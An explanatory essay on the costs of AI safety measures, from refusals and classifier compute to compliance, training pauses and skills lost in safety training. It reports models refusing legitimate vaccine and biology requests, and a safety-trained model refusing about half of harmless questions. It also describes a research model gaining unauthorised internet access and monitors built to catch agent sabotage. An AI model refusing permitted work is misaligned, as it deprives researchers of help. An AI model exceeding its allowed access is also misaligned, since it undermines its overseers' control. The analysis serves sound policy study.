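# The costs of AI safety measures: money, lost capability, power, privacy and fairness

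## What counts as a cost, and of which safety measures

AI safety measures are the steps developers take to keep an AI model from causing harm, whether through its own faults or through deliberate misuse. Developers remove dangerous material from the model's training text, train it to refuse some requests, screen what people ask it and restrict who may use it. Each measure involves some loss, part of which appears in the developer's accounts and part of which falls on other people.

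A researcher in Nigeria ran into one such loss while working on a vaccine against Lassa fever, a viral haemorrhagic disease. The federal government had called for vaccine designs after the disease resurged. The researcher's lab builds vaccines on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and needed to choose epitopes (the fragments of a virus that the immune system recognises) from the strains circulating in the country. The researcher reports in *When AI safety blocks vaccine research* that ChatGPT and Claude treated parts of the request as sensitive and withheld information. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, helped with the design, and the lab is now ready to mount the epitopes on phages for testing, according to the post. The post quotes no prompts and names no model versions, so readers can't judge how much the two American models withheld or whether rewording the request would have helped.

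The case does show who can lose when a model refuses a request. The researcher lost time, and possibly got worse help from DeepSeek than ChatGPT or Claude could have given. OpenAI and Anthropic, which make ChatGPT and Claude, lost some of the researcher's business, on top of what they had spent building the safeguards. They could also no longer see the work, which would matter a lot if the next such request came from someone dangerous. People in the regions where Lassa fever is endemic had no part in the exchange, but they stood to lose the most if the refusals delayed a working vaccine.

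In the policy sense, a cost is anything of value lost because of a measure, whoever loses it and whether or not it has a price. Economists call the decision-maker's share the private cost and the total across everyone the social cost. Either can be larger than the other. When the vaccine researcher moves from Claude to DeepSeek, DeepSeek can gain any revenue that Anthropic loses, so society loses only the difference in quality and the effort of switching. A delayed vaccine would be a large loss to other people but almost none to the developers.

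In *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell (2023) count money, freedom, privacy and lost good uses among the costs of preventing misuse, and note that losing a good use can also hurt people other than the user. The benefits of prevention can reach other people too, so a long list of costs doesn't by itself show whether a measure is worthwhile. They cite an estimate that internet users would receive 300 times as much spam if firms had not invested in filtering it, and email would be much less useful to everyone.

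### Measures applied to the model

Seven kinds of measure act on a model's training, its outputs or its availability. The earliest is filtering the training data to remove dangerous material before the model learns from it. *Deep Ignorance* tested this with harmless stand-ins for material on bioweapons. According to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), the models trained on the filtered data were less able to produce harmful information and did just as well on most other tasks. If a model has already learned the material, developers can attempt unlearning, which is further training meant to remove that knowledge while sparing the rest. Refusal training leaves the knowledge in place and rewards the model for declining certain requests.

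The remaining measures apply to a finished model. A safety classifier is a separate, usually smaller AI system that flags risky requests or answers. When a classifier flags a biology question put to Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, the question goes to the less capable Claude Opus 5, which the company calls a fallback (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Anthropic, 2026). Usage monitoring means looking across a customer's requests for a pattern of misuse and cutting off the account if one appears. CBS News reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had blocked scientists on such grounds (*Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons development*).

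Trusted access gives vetted users a model with looser safeguards. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as the same model with different levels of safeguards. Fable 5.1 is generally available, while only approved users get Mythos 5.1. A developer can also withhold the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model, including by removing its protections. Anderljung and Hazell note that users of early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion could disable its safety filter by deleting a few lines of code.

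A classifier is separate from the model, but it still counts as a model-level intervention because the developer applies it to everyone who uses the model, for any purpose. Measures on a deployed product are narrower. For instance, a hospital might restrict an AI tool to its own clinicians. Measures in society, such as spam filters, checks on orders for dangerous chemicals, and criminal penalties, act on what people do with the AI's output rather than on the AI itself. Measures that act later can take more facts into account, so *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer for lawmakers, describes early measures as blunter. But it also points out that the more precise, later measures require someone to monitor individual uses, and that this job may fall to firms that lack the money and have little reason to do it.

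### Whether safety can be a property of a model

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that the effort spent on making models safe is largely misplaced, because whether an output does harm depends on context that the model lacks. In their example, a phishing email is an ordinary email about a deadline and a link. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model never receives, so the only way to make a model refuse to write phishing emails is to make it refuse to write emails.

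Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar argument about bioweapons. Most of an attacker's questions would concern ordinary laboratory work, so a model that could never help an attacker would have to turn away bioengineers in general. They therefore object that safeguards on the model will miss real misuse and also refuse innocent requests "like an overzealous censor". The Lassa request is an example, since a question about viral strains reads the same whoever sends it. They would put most defences where attackers use the output, such as email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses. They acknowledge that these defences have costs too. Now that anyone can fake a realistic video, everybody has to relearn how to judge what is authentic, and the developers don't bear that burden.

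The essay allows exceptions, among them sexual images of children, which are harmful in any context. Narayanan and Kapoor first listed intimate images made without consent as another exception, but withdrew the example in a correction because a model cannot determine whether the person consented. They still call a blanket refusal to generate nudes a worthwhile trade. That judgment depends on how much the lost legitimate use is worth compared with the harm, rather than on what a model can determine, and the result differs between nudes and emails.

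Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replies in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some measures belong at the level of the model and others later, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. Anderljung and Hazell agree with the critics that restricting capabilities is often a blunt tool, but consider it justified where later measures are too weak, the possible harm is large and a targeted method exists. They cite two researchers who in 2021 reversed the scoring of a drug-discovery program so that it sought out toxicity. Running on a 2015 laptop, it listed over 40,000 toxic molecules within hours. They favor acting early because little can limit the damage once someone has released a chemical weapon, though they think checks on chemical suppliers probably matter even more than checks on the AI.

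Part of the critics' case is weaker than it was in 2024, when they could say that what a model told a would-be bioterrorist was readily available on the internet. By August 2026 Anthropic was reporting that Fable 5 outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give an attacker capabilities available nowhere else. The critics' point about context has held up better, and Anthropic concedes much of it. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of work on the toxic components of snake venom. Trusted access and monitoring are, in effect, attempts to supply the missing context by checking who is asking and what else they have asked.

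### Leike's three alignment taxes

People who work on AI safety use "alignment tax" or "safety tax" to mean the extra cost of making a model safe, compared with an equally capable model not made safe. In *Alignment Tax*, markovial warns that the word "tax" can mislead, because it covers developers' time, extra computing and lost performance as well as money. Nobody would have a reason to deploy the unsafe model if the tax were zero, and the safe model would be useless if the tax were total.

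Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, split the tax into three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax is a loss of ability, meaning that the safer model scores lower on some task than the original did. Leike also proposes converting this loss into the extra computing power needed to make up for it. This tax can be negative, as when most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT, a model trained to follow instructions, to models of similar size without that training. A development tax is the effort and expense of the safety work, including researchers' time, computing and pay for human raters. For InstructGPT, Leike's "pretty rough" guess was 5 to 20 per cent of what its predecessor GPT-3 had cost to develop. A time-to-deployment tax is the wait between having a trained model and having one safe enough to release. This wait was about nine months for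 GPT-3, and about three once OpenAI could reuse its code and data.

Leike wanted to know whether companies would adopt alignment techniques, and for that purpose mostly private costs matter. He counts refusals of legitimate requests as a performance tax because refused customers might leave. OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 launched with stricter safeguards than its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, and the competitors spread more widely, though Leike grants that other differences between the products could explain this. His accounting leaves out people who are neither developers nor customers, such as someone waiting for the Lassa vaccine.

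The gap between the cost to the developer and the cost to society is widest for withheld weights. A developer that keeps its weights private incurs no performance tax and hardly any development tax, and it keeps a product that rivals cannot simply copy, so the measure can save it money. The social cost can still be considerable, because outside academics cannot take the model apart. Anderljung and Hazell warn that when academics have less access to leading models, society is less able to scrutinise them and understand their effects.

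### Four questions to ask of a claimed cost

Claims about cost are hard to compare unless the reader knows the baseline, who bears the loss, whether the loss recurs and whether it is reversible.

The baseline is what would have happened without the measure, and there is usually more than one candidate. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Biologists lost a great deal compared with a launch without the block. But Anthropic says the alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months while it refined the classifier. Biologists lost little compared with that delay, since they would have been using older models anyway, and everyone else gained.

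The cost of a refusal also depends on whether the baseline includes other companies' models. In *Asking open models about molecular biology*, Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick (2026) asked several models about a way of breaking open human cells in patient samples, used when searching the samples for microbial DNA. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Four open-weight models all answered, and DeepSeek's, at its highest setting, scored 85 per cent for five cents, while the older Claude Opus 5 scored 75 per cent for $2.15. One question cannot rank the models, and Quick both wrote it and marked the answers, but the example shows how much the choice of baseline matters. The two scientists lost an answer of unknown quality if the baseline is an unguarded Opus 5.5, but two cents and some effort in switching if it is the next best model.

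The cost and benefit of a safety measure have to be measured against the same baseline. Narayanan and Kapoor call for assessing marginal risk, meaning the risk added to what existing models and other technologies already make possible. If an open-weight model will answer a question anyway, another model's refusal does little harm to scientists and little to stop an attacker. Blocking something that no other source offers has both a large cost and a large benefit.

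A total also doesn't show who bears the cost. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, from August 2026, set out new help for academic laboratories, but the company kept researchers in biology and chemistry on its Opus-class models. The loss may be modest when averaged over all of science, but it falls on two disciplines. Who bears the cost also depends on whether a policy prevents harm or responds to it afterwards. According to *Mapping AI Policy*, developers pay first for prevention and typically pass the expense on to consumers, whereas under a system that compensates harm after it happens, victims bear the loss first and sue later, if they can afford to.

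Some costs are one-off, while others recur with every use. Most of the development tax is one-off, since by Leike's account a model ten times larger takes a similar amount of alignment work. But Leike also expects present techniques to fail at some point on more capable models, and developers will then have to pay for new ones. A performance tax and the expense of running a classifier recur each time someone uses the model.

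Measures differ just as much in how easily they can be reversed. Anthropic rewrote the rules for its biology classifier and retrained it, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85 per cent in its own tests. In June 2026, after complaints, it also made visible a hidden limit on requests about developing frontier language models, and apologised for "the wrong tradeoff" (Fortune, 2026). Safeguards can also tighten again, and Constantinides and Quick found Opus 5.5 a step backwards. A developer that withholds its weights can still publish them later, but it cannot recall the copies once it has. That is a reason to begin strictly, provided the strictness does no permanent damage of its own, as it would if it delayed a vaccine by a year and people were permanently harmed by falling ill in the meantime.

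The easiest costs to count are the developer's own, in money, computing power and delay. Five other kinds affect more than the developer: abilities the model loses, legitimate requests that safeguards block, power concentrated among those who control capable models, privacy that users give up, and burdens that fall more heavily on some users than on others.

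## Money, computing power and delay

A safety classifier is usually a language model itself, so running it takes computing power. It processes the same text as the model it guards, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token takes about two arithmetic operations for every parameter in the classifier. The added expense therefore depends mostly on how big the classifier is compared with the main model. The developer pays it on every exchange, although hardly any are dangerous.

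*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports the extra computation used by an Anthropic system meant to block information about chemical weapons. One classifier checked the user's input, and a second scored the answer at every token so that it could stop the answer partway through. Together they added 23.7 per cent to the computation needed to run the model. Anthropic reports in *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* that it has since built a replacement that adds about 1 per cent.

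### How screening became cheap

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four versions of the system. It reports computation on a scale where the older pair of classifiers used 100.

| Version | How it screens | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Last generation | One classifier for requests, a smaller one for answers | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | One classifier judges the answer together with the request | 150 |
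| Two-stage cascade | A small classifier screens everything and passes suspicious exchanges to a larger one | 27.8 |
| Production version | A probe screens everything and passes suspicious exchanges to a classifier | 3.5 |

The first change replaced the pair of classifiers with a single one that checked each answer together with the request that prompted it, which made harmful answers easier to recognise. Screening then needed 50% more computation, because the new system used the larger model for everything, while the old one had used a smaller model to check answers.

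The next version added a smaller classifier, about a third of the size of the main one, which screened every exchange and passed roughly a tenth of the traffic on to the main classifier. If screening everything with the main classifier takes 100 units of computing power, the small one takes about 33 and the main one takes 10, for a total of 43. The small classifier can be oversensitive, because a false alarm leads to a second check rather than a refusal. The measured saving was larger, a factor of 5.4, but a newer and better optimised main classifier accounts for a factor of three by itself.

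The last step eliminated almost all the computation needed for the first check. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which the model uses to work out the next token. A linear probe multiplies each of these numbers by a weight learned from labelled examples, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the exchange is harmful. The probe needs little computation because the main model has already interpreted the text. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues calculate that a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, needs about 377,000 operations per token, and that a separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about eight billion, some 21,000 times as many.

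In a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the probe passed 5.5 per cent of exchanges to the classifier, and these accounted for nearly all the remaining expense. 3.5 per cent of the original 23.7 per cent overhead is about 0.8 per cent, close to Anthropic's figure. That figure is for Claude Opus 4, though, and the same classifier would add a larger percentage to the cost of a smaller model.

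Cunningham, Peng and colleagues give a general formula in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. The cost of a two-stage system is the cost of the first stage plus the cost of the second multiplied by the share of traffic that reaches it. If the probe costs 0.1 per cent of what the main model costs to run, the classifier costs 25 per cent, and 5.5 per cent of traffic reaches the classifier, the overhead is 0.1 + 0.055 × 25, or about 1.5 per cent. The 0.1 is only illustrative, since Anthropic keeps the design of its models confidential. The researchers also retrained just the last layer of the main model as a classifier, sharing all the earlier layers. At an assumed cost of 4.25 per cent, it detected harmful requests slightly better than a separate classifier costing 25 per cent.

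A cheap first check could weaken protection, because anything it misses never reaches the stronger classifier. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues raised this worry and had not tested their probes against people trying to fool them. Testers did try to fool the production version, and found 0.005 serious vulnerabilities per thousand attempts, against 0.019 for the previous generation. It also refused fewer requests. Anthropic was testing its own product, but these results suggest that it made the saving without weakening protection.

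Other kinds of monitoring still take a lot of computing power. OpenAI estimates in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that monitoring its advanced models during training and testing takes roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as running them. The design is similar, with detectors that check the model's activations at every token and pass suspicious cases to more powerful systems. But those systems look for any sign of unauthorised access, data theft or sabotage across a whole sequence of actions, including the model's reasoning and its use of tools. That is a much broader job than recognising questions about weapons, which probably explains most of the gap between 1 and 20 per cent. OpenAI won't bill customers for the monitoring, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, but the chips that do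 it can't be used for research or to serve those customers.

### Research, testing and compliance

Running costs grow with use, but the cost of designing and testing a safeguard is about the same for a thousand users as for a billion. For an early version of the first system, Anthropic invited 405 people to try to defeat it and offered up to $15,000 for a successful method. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent 4,720 hours on it, with a plausible range of about 3,200 to 7,400. Testing the production version took another 1,736 hours. Developers have to pay for testing again whenever they redesign a safeguard.

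Legal compliance also carries a large fixed cost. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to maintain processes for managing risk, governing data and keeping the system accurate and secure. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites estimates that compliance could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems, or add as much as 17 per cent to development costs. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) attributes the 17 per cent figure to Laurer and colleagues in 2021, three years before the Act became law, and the €400,000 figure to Koh and colleagues in 2024.

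Both figures are upper estimates rather than records of what companies have spent. They can't both be upper limits for a project that costs less than about €2.4 million, because €400,000 would be more than 17 per cent of its cost. They may also overstate the costs that the law adds, because a careful developer would manage risks and secure its system anyway.

The €400,000 would add 40 per cent to the cost of a €1 million project, 4 per cent to a €10 million project and 0.4 per cent to a €100 million one. Small firms may also face a higher bill for the same work. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) notes that they and individual developers often lack the legal expertise to interpret the requirements, so they have to pay for outside help. If some of them give up, larger companies will face less competition.

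The Act includes measures meant to offset part of this burden for smaller firms. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) lists them, including priority access to regulatory sandboxes (supervised settings for trying out a system), training and dedicated channels for questions. These measures help a firm work out how to comply, but the firm still has to do most of the engineering.

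People outside the company can also lose out. Meta declined to release an advanced model in the EU, citing regulatory uncertainty, according to *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*. A company that stays out of a market spends little on compliance there, but it gives up sales, and people in that market can't use the product.

### The cost of waiting

While a developer holds a model back, customers use an older one, investors wait for their return and competitors have time to catch up.

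OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a model in research gained limited access to the internet, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk*. It was the second halt in three months, and Yonhap's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models* (2026) reports that the company expects to need more. The halt affected only internal work, while ChatGPT and the service for outside developers kept running, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Chinese business newspaper 北京商报. OpenAI also decided to begin a new training run with more safeguards rather than restart the one in which the incident happened, so it lost some completed work as well as eleven days.

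Customers lost nothing at first, because the products they were using still worked, but they lose out if the next model reaches them late. Suppose that model would be worth ten cents a day more than the current one to each of 100 million users. Getting it eleven days late would cost them $110 million in total. These figures are hypothetical, but the actual loss would depend on how much better the new model is, how many people would use it, and whether the developer makes up the lost time. Some users may find the new model worth nothing extra, while for others, such as a laboratory working on a treatment, a few days could matter a great deal.

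Holding back a finished model affects customers sooner. OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra in the same month because it "didn't quite meet the bar", its head of safety systems told Beaumont (2026) in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and the company still had to balance that against unauthorised behaviour. Customers were partly waiting for a version that would do as they asked, so only the delay to the model's useful abilities counts as a loss.

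The halts also held up research. After an earlier incident in July, OpenAI moved its research into more tightly isolated computing environments, which it said had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", though it gave no figure. Many projects stayed on hold until engineers had moved them, starting with safety and alignment work. That order makes sense, but a pause made for safety can still interrupt safety research. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work, according to 北京商报. Their salaries may not have changed, but the company gave up the product work they would otherwise have done.

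*Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports OpenAI's claim that the September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for its next generation of models by six weeks, although no incident had forced it to. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for shared safety standards partly so that more cautious companies don't fall behind. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026) reports Altman's view that the shift towards safety will require sacrifices but be worth it.

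Shared standards would change who loses from a delay. When one company pauses alone, it may lose customers to a rival, but those customers still get a good model. If every company pauses together, none of them loses ground to the others, but customers can't switch to a newer model. A common pause is therefore easier for companies to accept, even though users may lose more from it.

### A cost that changes with capability

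The 1 per cent for classifiers and the 20 per cent for monitoring describe particular models at particular times. Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *Safety tax functions*, suggests treating the cost of safety as a function of how capable the technology is. For each level of capability, the function gives the investment in safety needed to avert the danger, as a proportion of the investment in capability. Both investments include everything spent so far and use the same unit, such as dollars or months of researchers' time.

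Suppose developers have invested $100 million in capability and need $10 million of safety work, a tax of 10 per cent. By the time they have invested $1 billion, they need $50 million of safety work. Spending on safety has risen fivefold, but the tax has fallen to 5 per cent. If they had needed $300 million instead, the tax would have tripled to 30 per cent.

Whether the tax rises or falls depends on the kind of problem. Engineers largely solved garbled signals with error-correcting codes, which now add only a small overhead. Cotton-Barratt calls such problems once-and-done. Computer security is an ongoing problem, because each new system gives attackers new openings. Many problems are a mixture, with a major solution followed by a smaller permanent overhead. The fall in the cost of Anthropic's classifiers fits that pattern so far, though a more capable model could still make the present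 design inadequate. Monitoring AI agents looks more like computer security, since each new ability gives monitors more to watch.

Cotton-Barratt expects the tax to peak and then settle at a long-run level. At the peak, developers are still paying to discover how to make the technology safe, and later they pay only to apply what they know. The height of the peak probably matters most for whether companies can coordinate to pay the tax, followed by how suddenly the peak arrives, how long it lasts and the long-run level. A tax that never exceeded 0.1 per cent would be fairly easy to collect, but one that required a thousand times as much spending on safety as on capability would need very serious coordination.

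A sudden jump in capability can mean that almost all new work has to go into safety for a while. Something similar happened at OpenAI over the summer, when the company saw early signs that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. It kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on hold while it tested its safeguards.

The function depends on how much risk people will accept, so Cotton-Barratt draws a separate curve for each level of risk. When people understand a problem well, the curves lie close together, and a little more money buys a lot more safety. For AI, the curves may be far apart, because nobody knows how hard the problem is. A developer could then spend 10 per cent on safety without knowing whether that was ten times the amount needed or a tenth of it.

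### Spending heavily on a few tasks

The usual objection to very expensive safeguards is that a company using them would lose out to competitors that didn't. One proposed answer is to use them only for the small share of tasks that could lead to catastrophe. A company might give those tasks to a slower, more thoroughly vetted AI agent, or have several other models check every step.

The average overhead of safeguards is the share of computing they make more expensive multiplied by the extra cost of each unit. If safeguards make 0.1 per cent of the work 100 times as expensive, the total bill rises by about 10 per cent (0.1 per cent × 99), which a company could probably bear. If they do the same to 1 per cent of the work, the bill rises by 99 per cent.

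The expensive treatment therefore has to be limited to a very small share of computing, not just a very small share of tasks. Developing a new frontier model is an obvious candidate for it, and takes far more computing than answering an email. If the most dangerous 0.1 per cent of tasks used 2 per cent of the computing, treating them this way would create an overhead of 198 per cent.

The share of traffic sent to the second stage includes false alarms. Anthropic's probe passes on 5.5 per cent of traffic, which works well because the second check costs only a fraction as much as the main model. If the second stage cost 100 times as much as the main model, the same 5.5 per cent would add about 545 per cent to the bill. The proposal needs either a far more selective screen or a cheaper intermediate check that clears most of the false alarms.

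Supporters suggest that companies could also arrange their work so that few tasks are dangerous. Businesses already do something similar by giving a few trusted employees access to the bank account and making everyone else submit a request. An AI agent that cannot reach a critical system needs less supervision than one that could alter it.

The proposal also assumes that the extra spending would reduce risk, which is uncertain if nobody knows how to make an agent reliable at any price. Companies would still have a reason to cut corners, because developing frontier models, the work where they compete hardest, would cost 100 times as much.

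Above all, the proposal assumes that companies can tell in advance which tasks are dangerous. It works only if catastrophic harm comes from a few recognisable tasks, rather than from many small actions or an ordinary task that goes wrong. The incident behind OpenAI's September pause is a reason to doubt this, though the harm was far less than catastrophic. According to 凤凰网, the agent that got onto the internet was working on a search task, which few people would have put among the most dangerous 0.1 per cent.

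## Abilities lost when the model itself is changed

Refusal training, unlearning and data filtering affect a model's weights, so they can change abilities that the developer did not mean to change. For example, safety training may make a model better at declining dangerous requests but worse at mathematics. A safety classifier runs outside the model and does not change its abilities.

### Measuring the loss

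Researchers usually take a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions, and subtract the model's score after safety training from its score before. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, write the loss as

Δ = Φ(before) − Φ(after)

where Φ is the score on the chosen tests. A model that falls from 70 per cent to 67 has lost three points. A negative Δ means that the model improved.

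The measured loss depends on which model is used as the baseline. A model that has only been pretrained continues text rather than answering questions, so customers would get little use from it whatever its scores. Sun, Zhang and colleagues start from models already trained to follow instructions and refuse some requests, so their figures measure the abilities lost in a second round of safety training.

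Comparing test scores before and after the change covers only the abilities tested, and small differences may be chance. GPQA Diamond, a popular test of graduate-level science, has 198 questions, so a score of 40 per cent has a margin of error of about seven points either way. The 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, has 30 questions, so one lucky answer adds 3.3 points. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, of which only 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. It also cites a study of 60 widely used benchmarks that rated 29 as highly saturated, meaning that the best models' scores were too close to tell the models apart.

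Points lost on a test are also hard to compare with money. Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* converts them into the extra computing power the safer model needs, at the time of use, to get back to the old score, for example by generating several answers and keeping the best. If the safer model has to write two answers to every question to match the original's one, it uses twice the computing power, and the tax is 100 per cent.

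Leike's second example contains a slip. The safer model needs the best of four answers, but only on 10 per cent of tasks, and Leike puts the tax at 4 × 10 per cent = 40 per cent. The original model would have written one answer to each of those tasks anyway, so only three of the four are extra. If one answer costs one unit, the average cost per task is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3

and the tax is 30 per cent. (Leike's multiplication would turn the first example into a tax of 200 per cent.)

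Expressing lost capability as a percentage tax helps to show when the loss matters. Leike thinks that even a 10 per cent tax might be prohibitive for a company whose customers can easily switch to a competitor. A developer that uses AI for its alignment research could bear a much higher tax. If that research would cost 1 per cent as much as developing the next model, a 1,000 per cent tax would raise it to only 11 per cent.

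But extra answers help only if one of them is right and there is a way to identify it. A model that has never learned a fact won't reliably produce it however many times it tries, so generating extra answers compensates better for weakened skills than for missing knowledge.

### The first measurements

*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) traces the study of the safety tax to Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic, who examined in 2021 whether aligned models were weaker than unaligned ones. They tried light alignment methods, and large models kept their performance.

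When OpenAI trained the first version of InstructGPT, released in 2022, the model's scores fell on some benchmarks for question answering and translation. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the training removed most of the loss. The training also made the model much more useful. On prompts from OpenAI's users, human raters preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to a GPT-3 with 175 billion. Leike adds that alignment training has sometimes raised benchmark scores.

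These gains came from training models to be helpful as well as harmless, so they don't show that teaching a model to refuse leaves its abilities intact. Leike similarly cautions that the raters' preferences leave out any loss from content restrictions.

In 2024 Yong Lin and colleagues reported that averaging each weight's values from before and after the training was a simple repair that worked well. The averaged model recovers some of its old skills but loses some of the new behaviour.

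### Safety training that overwrites skills

Training changes a model in small steps. At each step, the computer works out the gradient, a list of numbers showing how the error on the current examples would change if each weight increased slightly. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. The same weights serve many skills, and examples of refusals contain no information about translation or arithmetic, so a step that improves refusals can disturb weights that arithmetic depends on. Researchers call this loss of earlier skills catastrophic forgetting.

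Sun, Zhang and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, two stages of safety training on a set of 10,000 examples. The first stage trained it to imitate safe answers, and the second trained it to prefer safer answers to less safe ones. The table gives its scores before and after this training, along with the scores for two attempted repairs, weight averaging and orthogonal gradient projection.

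| Test | Original | Safety-trained | Weights averaged | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting harmful requests (StrongReject) | 56.6 | 99.9 | 83.3 | 94.5 |
| Safety on real users' prompts (WildChat) | 15.8 | 59.4 | 36.0 | 45.8 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 67.3 | 43.3 | 62.1 | 57.7 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 71.1 | 69.0 | 70.2 | 70.0 |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 1.9 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 3.3 |

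The safety training cut the model's instruction-following score by more than a third but hardly affected its general knowledge. A developer who checked only MMLU would have reported a loss of two points. Averaging the weights restored most of the lost instruction-following but made the model considerably less safe.

### Training at right angles to existing skills

Orthogonal gradient projection tries to prevent safety training from damaging a model's abilities, rather than repairing the damage afterward. It removes the part of each safety training update that would interfere with chosen skills.

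The developer first picks a small set of examples for each skill to protect, such as answering helpfully or answering truthfully. Between 100 and 200 examples per skill were enough in the experiments. For each set, the computer calculates a gradient, the direction of change in the weights that would increase the error on that skill fastest.

These directions usually overlap, so the computer makes them perpendicular. It scales the first to length one to get u₁. It then subtracts from the second the part that lies along u₁ and scales the remainder to length one to get u₂. If the subtraction leaves almost nothing, the second direction was nearly a copy of the first, and the computer discards it.

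Then comes the safety training. At each step the computer works out the ordinary safety gradient g, measures how far it points along each protected direction, and subtracts those parts:

g′ = g − (g · u₁)u₁ − (g · u₂)u₂

The weights move against g′ instead of g. Because the protected directions shift as the weights change, the computer recalculates them every few steps.

A model with two weights illustrates why this works. Suppose the protected direction is (1, 0), the safety gradient is (−3, 4) and the step size is 0.1. An ordinary step moves the weights by (0.3, −0.4). A small step changes the error on a skill by roughly the skill's gradient multiplied by the step, which here is 1 × 0.3 + 0 × (−0.4), so the error on the protected skill rises by 0.3. Projection removes the −3 and leaves (0, 4), so the weights move by (0, −0.4) and the error on the protected skill stays the same. However,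 the safety error falls by about 1.6 instead of 2.5.

The calculation is accurate only for small steps, because it treats the error as changing in a straight line. It also protects only the skills the developer chose, so the model may still lose any that the developer forgot to list. On another model, Qwen2.5 7B, the second kind of safety training cut the score on short factual questions from 3.3 per cent to 1.6 per cent. Protecting helpfulness alone brought it back only to 1.9 per cent, while protecting truthfulness brought it back to 3.2 per cent.

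Sun, Zhang and colleagues report that projection raised Llama's "average performance gain" from 19.7 to 33.0 per cent. Their scores show that this figure is the average percentage change across ten tests of safety and ability, so a small change on a test with a low starting score can greatly affect it. Llama originally scored 1.9 per cent on SimpleQA, compared with 0.3 per cent after ordinary safety training and 3.3 per cent with projection. That three-point difference adds 15.8 percentage points to the average gain, more than the whole reported improvement. On the other nine tests taken together, ordinary safety training did slightly better because of its higher WildChat score.

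Projection still recovered more than half of the lost instruction-following and kept most of the safety. On Qwen it recovered nearly all of the lost instruction-following, but general knowledge ended up lower than with ordinary safety training, at 70.6 against 72.1. Projection also took longer than ordinary training. In a comparison using only the first training stage, it took 2 hours 56 minutes, against 1 hour 49 minutes for ordinary training and 4 hours 5 minutes for mixing in 10,000 general examples.

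### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a long chain of working before they answer. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) concludes that they are often at least as vulnerable as ordinary models. Developers therefore have to train them for safety too, and Tiansheng Huang and colleagues (2025) reported that this training damages their reasoning.

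Xie, Huang and colleagues trained s1.1-7B, a small open reasoning model, on about 1,000 examples from the 2025 study, each pairing a harmful request with very brief reasoning and a refusal. The model's average safety score rose from 38.3 to 99.5 per cent. Its average score on four tests of reasoning and knowledge fell from 57.8 to 18.5, and its score on 500 hard mathematics problems fell from 81.4 to 10.2.

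One explanation for the lost abilities is that the training examples read nothing like the model's own writing. Other models or people wrote them, so the model learns an unfamiliar way of reasoning along with the refusals. The proposed remedy is to have the model reword each example before training on it. If a reworded version exceeds 5,000 tokens or comments on the task instead of doing it, a filter rejects it and the original example is used.

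Rewording the examples avoided about three-quarters of the loss in reasoning. The reasoning average fell only to 48.7, and safety stayed at 96.3. Rewording helped much less with another safety dataset, STAR-1, where it raised the average from 40.7 to 44.1, so unfamiliar wording is unlikely to be the whole cause.

The amount of training also matters. Accuracy dropped from 56.6 to 16.4 per cent as the number of original examples increased to 600, yet ten examples were enough to raise the average safety score to 89.3. Much of the damage may come from continuing to train long after the model has learned to refuse. However, the model trained on ten examples also refused about half of a set of harmless questions.

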